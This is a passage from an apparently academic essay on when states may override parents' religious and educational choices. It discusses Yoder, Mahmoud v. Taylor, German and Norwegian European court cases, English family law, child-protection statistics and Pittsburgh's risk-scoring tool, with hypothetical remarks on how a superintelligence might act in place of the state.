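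She is probably right about that overlap, so civic schooling will weaken some communities even if nobody intends it to. Citizenship less clearly justifies this for the Amish, who largely keep out of public life, than for groups that vote as a bloc. Claudia Mills's objection defeats the maximal version of the open future but not the modest one, because someone can admit that every upbringing closes off some options and still object to one that leaves a man unable to read a job advertisement in the language of the country he lives in.

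### Complaints that come twenty years late

Yochonon Lowen and Clara Wasserstein made roughly that objection about their own schooling. They had belonged to the Tash community, a strict Hasidic Jewish group in Boisbriand, north of Montreal, and left as adults with their children. By their account, Lowen's schooling was almost wholly religious and Wasserstein's included only a little secular teaching. Lowen finished with very poor English and French and no qualification that an employer would recognise. They sued the province of Quebec and the schools, and at the trial in 2020 they asked for a declaration that the authorities had failed in their duty to educate them. That December a Quebec judge refused, largely because the province had since tightened its supervision of such children's schooling and a declaration would change little.

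The case is a concrete example of the harm Feinberg had in mind, but it is less useful for measuring how common that harm is. The people who sue are those who managed to leave and were angry about what they found. Court records omit people who wanted to leave but did not dare, and most of those who are glad they stayed. The case also shows that Galston's condition can be met to different degrees. Lowen and Wasserstein did leave, but an ordinary school would have made leaving much easier.

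New York has debated since 2015 whether to act earlier. State law requires private schools to provide teaching "substantially equivalent" to that in public schools, the same phrase Wisconsin used in rejecting the Amish compromise. A group of former students, parents and teachers complained that dozens of Hasidic boys' schools in New York City, called yeshivas, taught little English or maths, and often none after about age thirteen. The state adopted enforcement rules in 2022, and the following year the city found that 18 schools fell short. New York's highest court upheld the rules in June 2025, but a month earlier the legislature had made it easier for the schools to qualify, including through standardised tests, and had delayed full compliance until the 2032–33 school year. A boy who is ten in 2026 will be about sixteen by then and will have finished nearly all his compulsory schooling.

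The yeshivas' defenders argue that years of closely reading and arguing over the Talmud train the mind at least as well as a public school does, and that the parents know exactly what they are choosing. For some boys this is surely true. But it doesn't answer the complaint about English, since a boy can learn to reason brilliantly in Yiddish and still be unable to fill in a hospital form. On the modest reading of the open future, the case for intervention is much clearer for the weakest of these schools than it was for the Amish, whose children had eight grades in English and an education that had visibly equipped them to earn a living.

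A superintelligence could not avoid the general rule by predicting which children will want to leave and teaching English only to them, because the teaching would affect whether they want to leave. Burger recognized this in 1972, when he wrote that a state which "saves" an Amish child by requiring high school will largely influence, if not determine, the child's religious future. Any forecast of what Vernon Yutzy would have chosen depends on whether he was sent to high school. Even an authority that knew everything about him would therefore have to decide whether to follow the choice he would make after high school or the one he would make without it.

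### Germany and the Wunderlich children

Germany takes nearly the opposite view from the Court in *Yoder*. Home-schooling has been illegal there since 1919, according to DW's *European court rules against German homeschooling family* (2019), and parents who don't want a state school must generally use an approved independent one. Dirk and Petra Wunderlich, from the state of Hesse, refused to send any of their four children to school. They paid repeated fines and kept teaching the children at home.

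In 2012 a family court gave the youth office the parents' right to decide on the children's schooling and where they lived. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Wunderlich v. Germany* (2019) describes what followed. The parents and children twice frustrated attempts to test what the children knew. On 29 August 2013 officials came to the house, and when the children would not come out, police helped to carry them out one at a time. The children spent three weeks in a children's home, where they sat two ninety-minute tests. They went home once their parents had agreed to send them to school, and attended for a year before their parents withdrew them again.

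Under Germany's harm threshold, a court may act only if a child's best interests are in danger and the parents cannot or will not avert the danger. The appeal court in Frankfurt said it could not remove parental rights merely to get a child "the best possible education". It found that these children were in danger because they belonged to no sports club or music school, their five hours of lessons a day included lunch, and they were growing up in what the court called a "symbiotic" family. It added that by defying the law, the parents were teaching the children that they could ignore any rule they disliked. The first court had gone further and held that it made no difference whether the children were learning enough, because at home they would not learn tolerance or how to hold their own against a majority.

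In August 2014 the appeal court gave the parents back the right to decide where the children lived. Tests had shown that the children's knowledge was "not alarming", and nobody was keeping them from school against their will. The court could also rule out an earlier fear that the father was a physical danger to them. It still called the refusal of school a danger to the children, but keeping them in school would have meant removing them permanently, which would hurt them more than being taught at home. The parents challenged the removal in Strasbourg and lost unanimously in 2019. The judges held that the authorities had acted reasonably on what they knew at the time, which was limited because the parents had blocked the tests.

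The European Court of Human Rights did not revisit the homeschooling ban itself. In *Wunderlich v. Germany*, a comment on the case, Monk (2019) stresses that the case concerned the measures Germany had used to enforce the ban. In earlier decisions, the court had accepted Germany's aim of preventing "parallel societies", a term that fairly describes what the Amish want to be.

The German threshold gave the Wunderlichs much less protection than its wording suggests. If keeping a child out of school is in itself a danger to her, every home-schooling family already meets the threshold, and the court only has to choose a remedy. The courts considered the children's actual condition only late in the case, and it helped the family. A superintelligence could have found out what the four children knew without removing them from their home, which would have avoided the worst part of the case. It would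 still have had to decide whether a well-taught child with few friends outside the family is in danger.

### What Mahmoud did to Yoder

For decades American lawyers treated *Yoder* as applying to hardly anyone but the Amish. Canopy Forum's *Yoders Rumspringa* (2026) recounts that advocates of religious exemptions often cited the case, but courts seldom relied on it to excuse children from lessons their parents disliked. In 1990 the Supreme Court also ruled that a neutral law applying to everyone does not usually violate religious freedom, and it explained *Yoder* as a special case that combined religion with parental rights.

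In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied *Yoder* to parents who were not Amish. A Maryland school district had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its English lessons for young children. At first it let parents take their children out of those lessons, but it later stopped. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox Christian parents sued, and the Court ruled for them by six to three. Justice Alito wrote that *Yoder* stated a general principle, not an exception for one sect. If a school's teaching "substantially interferes" with a child's religious development, or poses a very real threat of undermining the beliefs her parents want to pass on, the school must show that it has a compelling reason and has interfered no more than necessary, even if its policy is neutral.

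Parents who want to take their children out of school altogether have gained less. Alito explained Burger's remark that few sects could match the Amish by saying that the Amish had asked to withdraw from all conventional schooling after a certain age. Parents who make that claim must still prove that formal education as a whole interferes with their child's religious development, which is much harder than objecting to one book. The decision therefore gives most believers more control over particular lessons but does not exempt their children from school.

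Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the new test had no real limits and could reach a teacher's wedding photograph or lessons on women's rights. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025) agrees that it is unclear how courts will decide when teaching threatens a child's faith. The principle also works against religious majorities, since at least one court has cited *Mahmoud* in a case about displaying the Ten Commandments in classrooms.

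*Mahmoud* matters for the child's open future mostly because it protects parents where the modest version of that right would require something of them. To choose how to live, a child needs at least to hear that other people live differently, and compulsory lessons about other ways of life would usually teach just that. The parents had a fair complaint that the school went further, because it advised teachers to tell a doubting child that her comment was "hurtful". But courts that test whether a lesson undermines the parents' beliefs will sometimes count simple information as interference. The children's views played no more part in the decision than they had in 1972, though these children were much younger than Frieda Yoder.

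### A standard that rises with everyone else

In 1930, a girl in Green County could legally leave school after the eighth grade. Wisconsin raised the requirement in 1933, and when Frieda Yoder stopped at the same grade some decades later, the state prosecuted her father. The Amish had not changed what they taught or what they expected of their children. Burger noticed this, and described modern society as exerting "a hydraulic insistence on conformity to majoritarian standards". He also pointed out that anyone judging schooling has to choose its aim. A year or two of high school may be necessary to prepare a child for life as the majority live it, but may do very little to prepare her for life on an Amish farm.

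New treatments such as insulin change the threshold for intervention in medicine because they can save children who would once have died. In schooling, the threshold changes because people normally judge a child's education by comparing her with other children. The English statute explicitly compares a child's development with that of "a similar child", and for an Amish girl much depends on whether the similar child is Amish. If she is compared with all children, her deprivation grows whenever other children's education improves, even if she reads as well as her grandmother did.

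Suppose a superintelligence gives every child outside the Amish community an excellent private tutor, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old comes to know what a good graduate student knows now. Amish schools would look to outsiders much as a school that taught no reading looks today. They would fail a comparative test even if no one had become less tolerant.

Courts can instead use a fixed list, as a separate opinion did in *In re M.B.* (2025), a case before the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia. A baby's court-appointed guardian wanted him moved from an Amish foster family that had already adopted his three sisters. According to the court, her objections included that he would travel by horse and buggy, attend an Amish school only until he was 13 and have no medical doctor in the community. The trial judge refused to move him, citing *Yoder*. One justice on appeal thought *Yoder* was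 irrelevant, but every justice agreed that the boy should stay. The separate opinion went through the list of what state law promises a foster child, which does not include a car. The boy had his vaccinations, his check-ups and the surgery he needed, and the opinion concluded that he was being deprived of nothing on the list.

A fixed list of requirements for schooling might say that a child can read and write the language of the surrounding country, can do arithmetic, knows that other people live differently, and knows how to get help if she wants to leave. The Amish of 1972 would largely have met these requirements, but the worst of New York's yeshivas would not. The requirements would not rise as other children became cleverer.

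A fixed list can become inadequate if leaving gets harder. Burger assumed that employers would always want reliable people who were used to hard work. In an economy where machines do most of that work, a young man who left the farm might find no job he could do, and eight grades of schooling would no longer be enough to let him leave. But a superintelligence that can tutor children could tutor him too. If at twenty he could learn most of what he had missed in a few months, for free, White's worry about acquiring skills later would largely disappear, and so would much of the case for overruling his parents when he was fourteen. He would still have lost the years in between, and he would have to want the lessons.

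## Religious upbringing before three courts

Wisconsin objected to Amish parents keeping their children out of school after eighth grade, while the authorities in Bavaria objected to members of the Twelve Tribes, a small Christian church, caning their children.

### The Twelve Tribes

A Tennessee high school teacher founded the church, according to Fox News' *European court upholds German move to take kids from sect*. About 100 members lived together at Klosterzimmern. In August 2013 a television reporter gave the authorities hidden-camera footage of adults there caning children aged three to twelve. Former members told the local family court that parents wrapped babies tightly until about the age of three, to suppress any urge to move, and that the caning began after that. Whichever adult was looking after the children did the caning. The court made an order covering every child in the community.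 On 5 September the youth office took the children away with the support of about 100 police officers, who seized seven wooden rods.

In *Wetjen and Others v. Germany* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of two of the families. Neither appeared in the footage, and examiners found no marks on their children. The Wetjens would not say whether they had caned their son, but they quoted the Bible in defence of caning, and the father told a judge that a mild caning was neither violence nor abuse. The eldest daughter of the other family, the Schotts, confirmed that she and her two sisters had been caned.

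Both couples complained that Germany had taken their children because of the parents' faith. The judges in Strasbourg distinguished belief, which Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects absolutely, from acts done in the name of a belief, which the state may limit when they affect others. Parents may therefore press their religion on their children, even in an "insistent and overbearing" way, but they may not expose them to physical or psychological harm. The parents themselves had connected caning with the Bible, and although the German courts discussed the church's teachings, they acted because the children were likely to be caned.

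Britain's highest court had made the same distinction in 2005, in a case about evangelical Christians who believed that the Book of Proverbs obliged them to have misbehaving children beaten. Law & Religion UK's *Manifestation of belief and religious upbringing* (2012) quotes Lord Nicholls as saying that everyone may hold whatever beliefs he wishes but that acting on them must meet some modest minimum standards.

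This is a small concession to parents who believe God commands them to cane their children. The Twelve Tribes parents argued that forcing them to give up the practice forced them to give up their beliefs, and they had a point. But they lost a power over someone else's body, and a secular father who caned on principle would have lost it too. The Bavarian family court's argument was weaker when it added that caning from such an early age taught "unconditional obedience". Many religious parents teach obedience without hitting their children, and a court that counted the lesson itself as a harm would be judging the belief.

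The Strasbourg judges called removal a last resort, so they had to explain why milder measures would not be enough. They reasoned that training would have achieved little because the parents thought caning was right and showed no willingness to stop. Visits from the youth office could not keep the children safe at all hours, and even a couple who gave up caning could not have stopped other adults in the community from doing it. The German courts had also kept the order fairly narrow, sending the Schotts' fourteen-year-old eldest daughter back to the community that December because she was past the age for caning.

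The parents replied that separation had hurt the children more than any caning could. The Wetjens' son was two and still breastfeeding. He and his mother lived for three months in a supervised home, where he was unlikely to be caned, and then officials took him from her by force after she refused to wean him. The judges did not examine why that arrangement had to end, because the parents had complained only about losing their legal authority. They also did not weigh the harm of separation against the harm of caning. They relied on the Convention's absolute ban on degrading punishment, but declined to decide whether this caning was severe enough to breach it. Their conclusion still seems right for a practice that ran through nine years of childhood, but it would be hard to defend for an occasional smack, which German law also forbids. Germany admitted that the interim order had lasted too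 long and offered the two families €17,000 in all.

As with Amelia, an authority that could watch the home would have had little justification for removing the children, because it could have stopped each blow. The children would then have stayed with their parents, who would have gone on teaching them that God wanted them caned.

### Which Jewish school?

*Re G*, a 2012 English case, was a dispute over schooling that involved no violence. The parents came from Hasidic families, which belong to the strictly Orthodox, or Chareidi, Jewish community. They separated in 2010, and their five children lived with their mother by agreement and saw a lot of their father. The children were between three and eleven, according to Solicitors Journal's *Judge children's welfare 'by standards of 2012'*. The father wanted single-sex Chareidi schools. The mother, who had left the Chareidi community but still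 considered herself Orthodox, wanted co-educational "Modern Orthodox" schools, where most pupils had a television at home. Judge Copley, who heard the trial, chose her schools. The Court of Appeal agreed, in a judgment by Sir James Munby, who later sent the Darlington baby home to his father.

If the couple had stayed together and sent all five children to Chareidi schools, a council trying to take the children into care on that ground would almost certainly have failed to meet the legal threshold. No such threshold applied to the parents' own dispute. *In the name of God* (Eskerie, 2012) draws attention to a postscript in which Munby explained why. In care proceedings the state intrudes uninvited, but these parents had asked the court to settle their dispute, and it could not refuse.

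Refusing to intervene would not have been neutral, because when Victorian judges refused, fathers won. Suesspicious Minds' *Ultra Orthodox or Orthodox* reproduces Munby's account of an 1883 case in which the court would not interfere with a father's "sacred right" over his children. Since Parliament put mothers on an equal footing with fathers in 1925, courts have had no parent to defer to when the two disagree.

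Munby therefore had to say what welfare is. He defined it very broadly, as everything that bears on a child's development and her life as an adult. He noted that a judge dealing with a young child "may be looking to the 22nd century". Welfare includes happiness, which he understood as Aristotle's good life rather than as pleasure, though he declined to pursue the question of what a good life is. Legal Liberal's *Looking to the 22nd Century* (2012) explains that Munby thought the idea of doing what is best for a child stays fixed while its content changes with society. The judge must act as a "judicial reasonable parent" and apply the standards of reasonable men and women of the day, whom he described as broad-minded, tolerant and slow to condemn.

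Munby then named three aims of a reasonable parent in today's society: equality of opportunity, including between girls and boys; encouraging aspiration, which he called a virtue in itself; and bringing children to adulthood able to decide what kind of life they want. In short, the aim was to "maximise the child's opportunities in every sphere of life". This is the most demanding version of Feinberg's open future, and Munby presented it as what ordinary parents want.

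Copley's decision fitted these aims. The evidence was that a Chareidi education narrowed sharply after the exams English pupils take at sixteen and left girls almost no chance of a career in law or medicine. A court welfare officer feared that Chareidi schooling would teach the children to disapprove of their mother, who looked after them. She also thought that children from the mother's schools could return to the stricter life later, but children from the father's schools would be afraid to leave it.

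Her last point was strong, although part of the difficulty of leaving comes from how some communities treat those who leave. It also deserves more weight here than in most cases, because these children were already living partly outside the Chareidi world. Her point about their mother would not apply to parents who agreed with each other.

An authority that settles disputes between parents gains a good deal of power without ever having to meet the threshold for overriding them both. Most couples settle these disputes themselves, partly because a lawsuit is slow, expensive and miserable. If a superintelligence would rule immediately and for free, a parent who expected it to agree with them would have a strong reason to ask. Its idea of a good childhood would then prevail in every home where one parent shared it.

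### Can a judge stay neutral?

Munby thought judges could be neutral about religion. He wrote in *Re G* that it is not for a judge to weigh one religion against another, and that all religions are entitled to equal respect so long as they are socially acceptable. He did not consider forced marriage or female genital mutilation socially acceptable.

The best argument for his view starts from what judges used to do. Munby (2013), in *Law, Morality and Religion in the Family Courts*, a speech to family lawyers, recalled that in 1878 the court took Annie Besant's seven-year-old daughter from her because she had published a book on contraception. In 1902 another judge removed a girl's guardian, her aunt, after the aunt became a Roman Catholic. He thought that seeing her aunt worship in a different church might disturb the girl's confidence in her own Protestant faith. *Re G* looks scrupulous by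 comparison. Munby asked what each school would do to five children's education, friendships and relations with their parents, not whether God requires boys and girls to study apart. He would have asked the same about two secular schools.

He also quoted at length from a 1975 dispute between an Anglican father and a Jehovah's Witness mother, in which Lord Scarman warned that judges risk exaggerating the dangers of an unpopular sect and said that a child may do perfectly well without birthday parties. James Wilson, replying to Eskerie's article, added in the court's favour that both parents had proposed religious schools, so the court was not imposing a secular education on anyone. A school that leaves the most choices open seems to leave the decision about religion to the children.

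Eskerie agreed with the result but suspected that he did so because he shared the judge's values. He thought it would not be "a wild gamble" to bet on the more liberal option winning every such case. This alone would not disprove neutrality, since a fair rule can still favour one side more often. The problem is that the judge's reasons depend on values a Chareidi father may not share. He may rank aspiration and career opportunities well below piety and community, and may not regard the opportunity to leave the faith as a good at all. Eskerie wrote that a devout parent has a duty to keep her child on the true path, and that the chance to follow a different one is far from desirable. A judge who counts that chance as a benefit has taken a position on how people should live, even if he has taken none on religious doctrine.

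The standard also changes with majority opinion. Five years later, in the Court of Appeal's *In the matter of M (Children)* (2017), Munby and two colleagues found judgments from 1977 to 1991 about the supposedly bad influence of gay parents "very uncomfortable" reading. The judges who wrote those judgments had also applied what they took to be the standards of reasonable people.

That case concerned a father who had left a Chareidi community in Manchester to live as a woman. The trial judge found that her five children would suffer serious harm without her, yet he refused to let them see her because the community would probably shun them if they did. The appeal judges asked how a broad-minded and tolerant parent could reach a result dictated by practices that the trial judge himself had called discrimination, and they sent the case back. The court had no neutral option, because refusing contact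 would separate the father from her children and ordering it would override the community's rule about whom its children may meet.

A court can therefore be neutral about doctrine, and *Re G* comes close, but anyone who applies the best-interests test must take a view of the good life, because deciding what is best requires ranking goods. A harm threshold also requires a ranking, but a much shorter one. People who disagree about almost everything else mostly agree that a child should not be in pain, though the Twelve Tribes are an exception.

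### A Muslim mother and a Christian family

Judge Copley only had to choose between two schools. Norway's child welfare services took over the whole of a boy's upbringing.

*Abdi Ibrahim v. Norway* (2021), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a boy identified as X. His mother, Mariya Abdi Ibrahim, fled Somalia while pregnant and still a minor, gave birth in Kenya in 2009 and reached Norway a few months later. In September 2010 she and X moved into a residential centre for parents and children. After a week, its staff reported that the baby's life would have been in danger if they had not protected him.

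Officials looked for a Somali foster family. They met one woman but judged her home unsuitable and thought that, as a single mother of two, she might not have the time. They also considered an Afghan Muslim couple but decided that Afghan and Somali cultures were too different. In December 2010 X went to live with a Norwegian couple who were active members of an evangelical church. The courts allowed his mother to see him for six hours a year.

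At a meeting in 2012, his mother asked that he not eat pork or go to church. The caseworker told her that the foster parents respected her religion and would teach him about Somalia and Islam, but that he would follow their routines, including going to church. His mother said he would then become "like them". The caseworker agreed that the family would influence him, but said he could choose when he grew up, because in Norway parents cannot choose a religion for their children. The caseworker said a visit to the mosque with his mother might be possible one day, "but not now".

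The caseworker seems to have meant this kindly and probably thought it was neutral, but someone had chosen a religion for this child, at least for the time being. The foster parents were more candid when they told a psychologist that they had passed on Christian culture because it was what they knew.

In 2013 the authorities applied to let the foster parents adopt him. His mother no longer asked for him back, because she accepted that he had become attached to them. She asked only that he stay in foster care, so that she could see him and he could keep his roots. The foster parents did not want an adoption with visits, and they planned to baptise him and change his name. In 2015 a majority of Norway's High Court, an appeal court, authorised the adoption. The court assumed that X, then five, regarded the foster family's values as his own, and therefore gave his mother's religion less weight.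 The effect of the state's decision to place him with Christians thus became a reason to make the placement permanent.

The Grand Chamber, a panel of seventeen judges that hears the European Court's most important cases, ruled unanimously for the mother in December 2021. It found that Norway had violated her right to family life, read in the light of her freedom of religion. The High Court had mainly considered what would happen if X left his foster parents, which nobody was proposing, instead of why he should never see his mother again. It had little evidence that her visits harmed him, because there had been so few. It had given more weight to the foster parents' dislike of visits than to her interest in them. It had also treated the possibility that she would go back to court as a reason for adoption, though she had a right to do so. Norway had not taken due account of her interest in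 X keeping "at least some ties" to his cultural and religious origins.

But the judges did not say that a Muslim child must go to a Muslim home. The authorities had "an obligation of means, not one of result", and the judges accepted that Norway had looked for a more suitable family. They did not forbid adoption across religions. They also did not tell Norway to reopen this adoption, because the Convention also protects the family life X now had with his adoptive parents. His mother received €30,000 for her legal costs but nothing for the loss of her son, because her lawyers had claimed too late. Two judges who dissented on the money noted that she might never have contact with him again. Loibl (2022) thinks the judgment strengthens the position of parents in her situation. It probably does, but it came too late to help her much.

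The AIRE Centre, an organisation that intervened in the case, pointed out that most Christians think a child becomes Christian through baptism, while Muslims and Jews think a child is born into the religion. In the Muslim view, X had a faith from birth, and baptism would convert him. A Norwegian official who thinks a baby has no religion until he chooses one is taking a side in this disagreement.

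### What an authority puts in place of the parents

Stopping a blow or giving a blood transfusion decides almost nothing about how a child is brought up, while choosing her school decides a good deal. Taking over her care means deciding all of it, including what she eats, who her friends are and whether anyone around her prays. A superintelligence that raised a child, or became the tutor she talked to most, would have to respond when she asked what happens to people after they die. It could give her parents' answer or its own. It could also describe several answers and let her choose, but that was the caseworker's approach, and X's mother had good reason not to find it neutral.

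Repeating the parents' answer would show them the most respect, but the superintelligence would still have to decide which of their teachings to pass on. If it were raising a child from the Twelve Tribes, it would presumably teach her the church's prayers but not the church's belief in caning children.

A superintelligence could also place the child with a human family and leave the upbringing to them, but it would still have chosen the family. Norway could cite a shortage of foster parents from minority backgrounds, but an authority that could find or train a suitable family for any child would not have that excuse. If it placed a Muslim boy with Christians, that would be its own decision about his religion.

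## How far child protection reaches, and what removal does to children

Only a judge can make a care order, but most families reported to child protection never see a judge. A teacher or police officer reports a concern, a social worker looks into it, and the matter usually ends there. Finding out whether the threshold has stayed narrow in practice therefore requires counting the families that social workers investigate as well as the children they remove.

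### Investigations and removals in England

England's "significant harm" test limits what a court may order, but a council can investigate a family well before that test is met. Section 47 of the *Children Act 1989* requires a council to make enquiries whenever it has reasonable cause to suspect significant harm to a child, whether the harm is already happening or only likely. The council does not need a judge's approval. Social workers visit the family, see the child and check with her school, her doctor and the police. If they still think she is at risk, they call a conference of professionals and relatives to decide whether she needs a child protection plan. Under a plan, social workers visit regularly and the parents are given a list of things they must change, but the child normally stays at home.

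The Department for Education's *Characteristics of children in need* (2010) reports 87,700 of these enquiries in 2009–10, the first full year for which the government collected records. The department's *Children in need* reports 230,590 in the year to March 2025, the most so far. The table compares the two years. Its figures for children in care come from the department's *Children looked after in England including adoption* (2010) and *Children looked after in England including adoptions* (November 2026).

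| England | Year to March 2010 | Year to March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to children's services | 603,700 | 632,830 | +5% |
| Section 47 enquiries | 87,700 | 230,590 | +163% |
| First child protection conferences | 43,100 | 72,100 | +67% |
| Children on protection plans at year end | 39,100 | 49,420 | +26% |
| Children in care at year end | 64,400 | 82,910 (March 2026) | +29% |

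England also had about 11% more children by 2025, so teachers, police and neighbours were referring a slightly smaller share of children than in 2010, while councils were opening enquiries at well over twice the earlier rate. Councils confirmed their suspicions and held a conference in about half of enquiries in 2010, but in fewer than a third in 2025. The number of enquiries that ended without a conference rose from about 45,000 to about 158,000.

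Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping. But the count starts in 2009–10, when anxiety was already high after the outcry over Peter Connelly, a London toddler who died of his injuries in 2007 after social workers, doctors and police had seen him dozens of times. A count that began a few years earlier might show an even steeper rise.

The proportion of children in care grew much less, from about 58 per 10,000 to 69. Of the 82,910 children in care, some are there because their parents agreed to it, and 6,000 are asylum seekers who arrived without their parents. Adoptions from care, many of them against the parents' wishes, fell to 2,720 in the year to March 2026, about half the number in the mid-2010s. The fall began soon after the Supreme Court held in Re B that a court may order adoption against the parents' wishes only when nothing else will do, and many people in the field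 think the ruling helped to cause it.

Yearly totals do not show how many children social workers eventually look at, because new children come in every year. For *Referrals and Child Protection in England*, Bilson and Martin (2016) sent freedom of information requests to every English council about children born in 2009–10. Three-quarters of the councils supplied data, covering more than half a million children. By their fifth birthdays, 22.5% of the children had been referred to social services, about one in nineteen had been formally investigated, and 1.74% had spent time in care. Leaving out a few councils with implausibly high or low figures lowers the referral rate only to 21.8%.

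Bilson and Munro found in *Adoption and child protection trends for children aged under five in England* that social workers had investigated one in sixteen of the children who turned five in 2016–17. That was 35% more than among children who turned five in 2011–12, and the number who went through an unfounded investigation rose by 60%.

### Investigations and removals in the United States

Researchers estimated in 2017 that 37.4% of American children go through a child-protection investigation before they turn 18. For Black children the estimate was 53%.

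The researchers estimated, for each age, the chance that a child with no earlier investigation would have a first one, and then combined these chances. They did not follow a group of children from birth to adulthood. If the chance were the same number *h* at every age, the share of children investigated by 18 would be 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>18</sup>, or about 38% when *h* is 2.6%. The method assumes that the rate for each age stays the same while a child grows up.

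In *Cumulative Prevalence of Confirmed Maltreatment and Foster Care Placement for US Children*, Yi, Edwards and Wildeman used the same method to estimate that about 11.7% of children have a confirmed case of maltreatment by age 18, a share that barely changed between 2011 and 2016. So for every child with a confirmed case, roughly two others go through an investigation that confirms nothing.

Reporting laws produced much of this scrutiny. In 1962 the paediatrician Henry Kempe and his colleagues described the "battered-child syndrome", and within a few years every state required doctors to report suspected abuse. States later extended the duty to teachers and many others. According to the law professor John Myers, agencies received about 60,000 reports in 1974 and more than a million in 1980. Abuse cannot have risen that much in six years, so most of the increase must have come from people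 reporting, and agencies counting, cases that had previously gone unrecorded. England is preparing to make it compulsory to report child sexual abuse, according to the Department for Education's *Improving help and child protection*, so its referrals may rise as well.

Removals, by contrast, fell. About 550,000 American children were in foster care in 2000 and about 343,000 in September 2023, although the country had roughly the same number of children in both years. A 1997 federal law shortened stays by pushing states to find children permanent homes sooner, but fewer children also entered care. In 2018 Congress let states spend some foster-care money on services meant to keep families together.

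The official count leaves out some separations. An agency sometimes persuades parents to send a child to live with relatives by hinting that it will otherwise go to court. The law professor Josh Gupta-Kagan calls this "hidden foster care", and nobody has a reliable national figure for it. The practice may account for part of the fall in the official count, though probably not most of it.

### How the meaning of harm widened

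When the English government told councils to keep registers of abused children in 1974, it had in mind "non-accidental injury", such as babies with broken bones. A 1980 circular added emotional abuse, and sexual abuse became a separate category later that decade. The Children Act 1989 included damage to emotional and social development in the legal definition of harm. Parliament later extended that definition to cover harm from seeing or hearing someone else being ill-treated, a change that took effect in 2005. Under the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, a child who sees or hears domestic abuse is a victim in her own right if she is related to the abuser or the person abused.

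The newer categories now make up much of child protection work. In March 2025, neglect was the initial ground for half of all protection plans in England and emotional abuse for 37%, according to the Department for Education. Bilson and Martin report that plans for emotional abuse rose by 54% between 2010 and 2015, while plans for physical abuse fell.

In 1979 Sweden became the first country to forbid parents to hit their children, and more than sixty others have followed, including Germany in 2000. Scotland's ban took effect in 2020 and Wales's in 2022. For England, Parliament narrowed the defence of "reasonable punishment" in 2004 but did not abolish it. Sweden's ban carried no penalty of its own, because it was meant to change what parents thought normal. Swedish parents now smack far less than they did in the 1960s, though the decline began before the ban. A state can therefore widen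 its idea of harm without taking more children away.

Some people see this history as threshold drift, in which the grounds for intervention widen over time. Others think the authorities were slow to notice harms that had always been there. Sexual abuse best supports the second view. Children suffered it in 1974, when the registers had no category for it, and almost nobody now thinks the state was wrong to add one.

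The case for counting emotional abuse is also fairly good. In 2012 Rosana Norman and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that people who had suffered emotional abuse as children had about three times the odds of depression, compared with about one and a half times for physical abuse. These are associations, and many of the studies relied on adults' memories, so they cannot show how much of the depression the abuse caused, but they give no reason to think that emotional abuse is a trivial harm.

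Better recognition of harm explains the legal definitions better than it explains the number of investigations. The definition of harm in the *Children Act 1989* has not changed since 2005, but English enquiries have more than doubled since 2010. Social workers also confirmed a much smaller share of their suspicions than before. That share would probably have stayed about the same if they had only become better at spotting harm they used to miss. Social workers now seem to investigate on weaker suspicion.

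Fear of missing another case like Peter Connelly's probably explains part of this. Councils told officials that referrals rise when the media pay more attention to child protection, according to the Department for Education's *Characteristics of children in need in England, 2013-14* (2014). Social workers may face front-page coverage for ignoring a dangerous family, which is worse than the complaint they might get for investigating a harmless one.

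Bilson and Martin describe a similar pattern in Canadian research. Over ten years, investigations of urgent cases, such as sexual abuse or injuries that needed a doctor, stayed level, while investigations prompted by broader worries about a child's well-being more than doubled.

Bilson and Martin point to research showing that investigations frighten and shame parents even when the social worker finds nothing, and that these parents often refuse voluntary help afterwards. Most of this burden falls on poor families. In a large study of the West Midlands, children in the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods were about eleven times as likely to be in care or on a protection plan as children in the richest tenth. Some of that gap reflects real need, because poverty makes it harder to look after children, but an investigation does not relieve poverty. Bilson and Martin also cite a 2009 review that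 found no programme proven to stop neglect from recurring. Today a teacher might well call the council about a tired girl like Nina, who does her homework in a restaurant booth. The council could investigate her parents and still have little help to offer them.

Courts have sometimes reversed such expansions. Around 2000, New York City was taking children from mothers beaten by their partners, on the theory that a mother neglects her child by letting the child see the violence. In *Nicholson v. Scoppetta* (2004), the state's highest court ruled that a child's exposure to violence against the mother is not enough by itself to prove neglect. It also told judges to weigh the risk of leaving a child at home against the harm of removing the child.

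### A risk score in Pittsburgh

Since August 2016, a computer model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports warrant a visit. State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations of abuse, so the tool matters mainly for the remaining calls, which mostly allege neglect and which staff may dismiss without a visit.

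The county had already linked its records on child protection, jail, juvenile probation, public benefits, and treatment for mental illness and addiction. A team led by the researchers Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein fitted a statistical model to past calls. For each child named in a new call, the model estimates the chance that the county will take her from her home within two years if it investigates. The program converts this estimate into a score from 1 to 20, where each score covers 5% of past cases and 20 is the highest risk.

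The staff member who takes a call reads the allegation, looks up the family and then runs the tool. Staff still decide whether to investigate, but above a certain score the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the tool. The caseworker who visits the family does not see the score, and the county does not use it to decide on removal.

The model predicts what the county will do, not whether a child will be abused. If caseworkers have been too quick to remove children from certain kinds of family, it will learn to rate those families as risky. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected that it also has far more data on poor people. Drug treatment through a public programme appears in the county's records, while treatment at a private clinic may not.

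Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University calculated that if the county had simply followed the tool's scores in its early years, it would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than that of white children. The actual gap was 9 points, because staff often disagreed with the tool. In a 2023 analysis, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found that the tool would rate about a third of Black households as high risk, compared with a fifth of other households. They traced part of the gap to the designers' choices, such as giving a whole household the score of its highest-scoring member.

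Supporters compare the tool with earlier practice. A county-commissioned Stanford evaluation found that after 2016 staff became modestly better at identifying children who needed help. The gap between the rates at which the county opened cases on Black and white children narrowed, partly because it opened more cases on white children. A later study also found that the tool reduced racial disparities, though two of its three authors had helped to build the tool.

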